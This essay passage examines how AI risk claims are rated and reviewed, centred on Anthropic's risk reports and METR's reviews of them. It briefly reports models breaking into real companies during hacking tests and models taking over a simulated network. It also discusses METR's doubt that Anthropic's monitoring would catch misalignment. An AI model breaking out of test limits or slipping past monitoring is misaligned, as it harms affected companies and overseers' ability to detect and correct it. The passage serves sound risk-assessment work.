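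Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's previous report had rated it as very low. Anthropic set out its argument as eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and added a list of limitations. This layout lets a critic identify the step that fails.

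In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

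Someone who reads only that METR agreed could easily conclude that the safeguards work. Whether a low rating depends on safeguards or on weak models becomes important when the next model arrives. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model would try to cause a catastrophe, a 1 percent chance that it is capable enough, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards fail. If these are independent, the overall risk is 0.05 percent. If the next model has a 50 percent chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.5 percent, fifty times as high. A low rating that depends on weak models therefore has to be checked again with every stronger one.

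An earlier review shows the same gap between a conclusion and the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a staff survey with too small a sample, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

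In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also distinguished low risk from being below a warning threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company can owe the public extra precautions before the danger is high, so showing that the risk is low doesn't show whether a threshold has been crossed.

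METR's access has since improved. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. But the public doesn't necessarily see more of the evidence, so it still largely has to trust METR. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

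Preparing for a reviewer can also expose mistakes. In August, while Anthropic was collecting records for METR of the tests in which its models had broken into real companies, it found some that its first search had missed. These included a fourth break-in, from January 2026 (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

### Nine things to state

No existing standard covers everything a reader needs, but a vendor, laboratory or think tank could draw a one-page list from them. The list applies to reassuring claims as much as to alarming ones.

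| Item | What the author should state | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Claim type | Whether the claim is about capability, uplift, use, success or total harm | Taking a demonstration for criminal practice |
| Population and denominator | What was counted, out of how many, and who was left out | Dividing by the wrong total |
| Comparison without AI | How the same attackers would do with other tools, or that nobody has checked | Crediting AI with the whole result |
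| Attacker and cost | Who attacks, with what access at the start, and what the whole attack costs | Pricing one step and forgetting the rest |
| Evidence others can check | Data, logs or outside reviewers, and what is being withheld and why | Repeating one company's word as though several had confirmed it |
| Confidence | A probability, and separately how good the evidence is | Mistaking a guess for a measurement |
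| Expiry date | When the data end, and the date or event after which nobody should rely on them | Judging today's models by old ones |
| Conflicts of interest | Who paid, what the author sells, and who could edit the text | Reading an advertisement as research |
| A result that would change the conclusion | An observation that somebody could actually make | Claims that fit any outcome |

Recommendations need the further test of whether they block a step of the attack that the author describes.

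An incident rate is misleadingly low when its denominator includes records in which the incident couldn't have happened. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Dividing four by 481 million gives about one incident in 120 million records. But most of those records didn't come from hacking tests in which the model could reach the internet, so almost none of them could have contained such an incident. The total shows how thoroughly Anthropic searched. Estimating how often its models break out during hacking tests would require dividing by the number of tests in which they could have.

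An assessment can disclose conflicts of interest in a few lines. METR (2026) did so in its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, stating that it had worked under an unpaid agreement and had written the first draft, which Anthropic then had the chance to edit. Readers can decide for themselves how much that matters.

### The ransomware claim, rewritten

With the information in their own paper, Siegel and colleagues could have written this in April 2025:

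> **Ransomware gangs that may use AI, 2024.** This is a claim about which gangs use AI; we did not measure how many attacks involved it. We counted 2,811 attacks in 2024 by ten gangs that we selected, and left out all other gangs. The eight that we suspect of using AI carried out 2,272 of these attacks, or 81 percent, compared with 82 percent in 2023. We cite research on AI use for only one of the eight, FunkSec, which carried out 74 attacks, and we have low confidence that the other seven use AI. We do not know whether AI helped any gang attack more often or more successfully, or what it cost them. We attach the list of attacks and our evidence for suspecting each gang. Our data end in December 2024 and should not be used to describe attacks after 2025. Two of us work for Safe Security, which sells AI security products. We would stop listing a gang as a suspected AI user if its leaked chats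 or seized computers showed that its members did not use AI.

The list of attacks was not released. Publishing this version would have required releasing it and changing the paper's title.

The rewritten claim doesn't help an official who wants to know how common AI-assisted ransomware is, because the study never measured that. Measuring it would take a random sample of attacks and a thorough investigation of each one. The margin of error would be at most about 10 percentage points with 100 attacks and at most about 5 with 400. These margins don't account for AI use that the investigations fail to detect.

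### What to keep secret

Authors have good reasons to withhold some evidence. Describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, and naming a victim may invite lawsuits or further attacks. Listing the attackers' servers shows them what investigators know, although this matters less once they have been caught and have moved on.

But companies also withhold information to protect their business, as when Anthropic removed evidence that could help its competitors. That may be legitimate too, but a reader should know which reason applies. An author can nearly always state what kind of evidence is missing, why, and whether the conclusion depends on it. At the top of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on risks at four AI companies, METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it explicitly notes this.

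If publishing the evidence would do harm, an outside investigator can still examine it privately and confirm the main facts. METR found that it couldn't describe some redactions clearly without revealing what it had agreed to keep secret. In such cases the author should state a lower confidence for readers who haven't seen the evidence, and shouldn't expect the public to be as sure as the company is.

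### When there is no time for proof

A careful study can be out of date by the time it appears. If the time horizons AISI measures double every 4.7 months, a study that takes a year describes models with time horizons about a sixth as long as those of current models. Even METR's lightweight review of the misalignment argument came out nearly ten weeks after Anthropic's report, and by then Anthropic had introduced a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

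This is a serious objection to requiring a randomised trial before anyone publishes an assessment, but it doesn't excuse ignoring the other standards. Authors already know their denominator, the age of their data and who funded them, and can write these down in an hour. Only the comparison without AI and the outside check regularly take weeks or months.

Waiting for proof from real attacks can also leave defenders too little time to prepare. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported came only about five months after Mythos Preview's first network test. A hospital that needed a year to reorganise its network would have been too late even if it had started on the day of the test.

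Such a hospital needs a probability more than proof. Suppose the work costs $2 million. If AI-assisted attacks become common, the hospital expects to lose $15 million without the work, and the work would prevent 80 percent of that loss, or $12 million. It should go ahead if the chance that such attacks become common is above about 17 percent (2 divided by 12). On the British scale, an "unlikely" development is probable enough to justify the work. A "highly unlikely" one could be above or below that threshold, so the hospital should ask for the number.

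A good warning will also often be followed by no attacks. If the chance of attacks is 20 percent, the hospital is right to pay for precautions, even though four times out of five the attacks won't come. One quiet year doesn't discredit the people who gave the warning, but they should keep a public record of their warnings so that others can score their accuracy.

An early warning can therefore do without a comparison, an outside check and a count of real attacks, as long as the author admits that they are missing. The other items have to stay. The expiry date and the result that would change the conclusion are even more important than usual, because otherwise a warning based on thin evidence can stay in circulation for years. A warning about AISI's December test might read as follows, with a probability that is only an illustration:

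> **Early warning: AI models can take over a simulated company network (1 December 2026)**
>
> This is a claim about capability. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in every completed run, and the fastest run cost about $50. Their safeguards were off and no security team was watching. OpenAI, which makes the models, gave the testers access. Nobody has tested the models on this network against human defenders or compared them with human attackers. We have no evidence that criminals can use them in this way. We think it likely (55–75 percent) that anyone will be able to download an equally capable model by the end of 2027. Our evidence is limited because it comes from the gap between earlier open and closed models. This warning expires on 30 June 2027. We will withdraw it sooner if an ordinary company security team stops the models in nearly every run.

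The words "early warning" belong in the title, where people who repeat the claim are most likely to keep them. ESET's caveat about PromptLock got lost because it appeared below the headline. When the warning expires, whoever issued it should publish the outcome under the same title, even if nothing happened.
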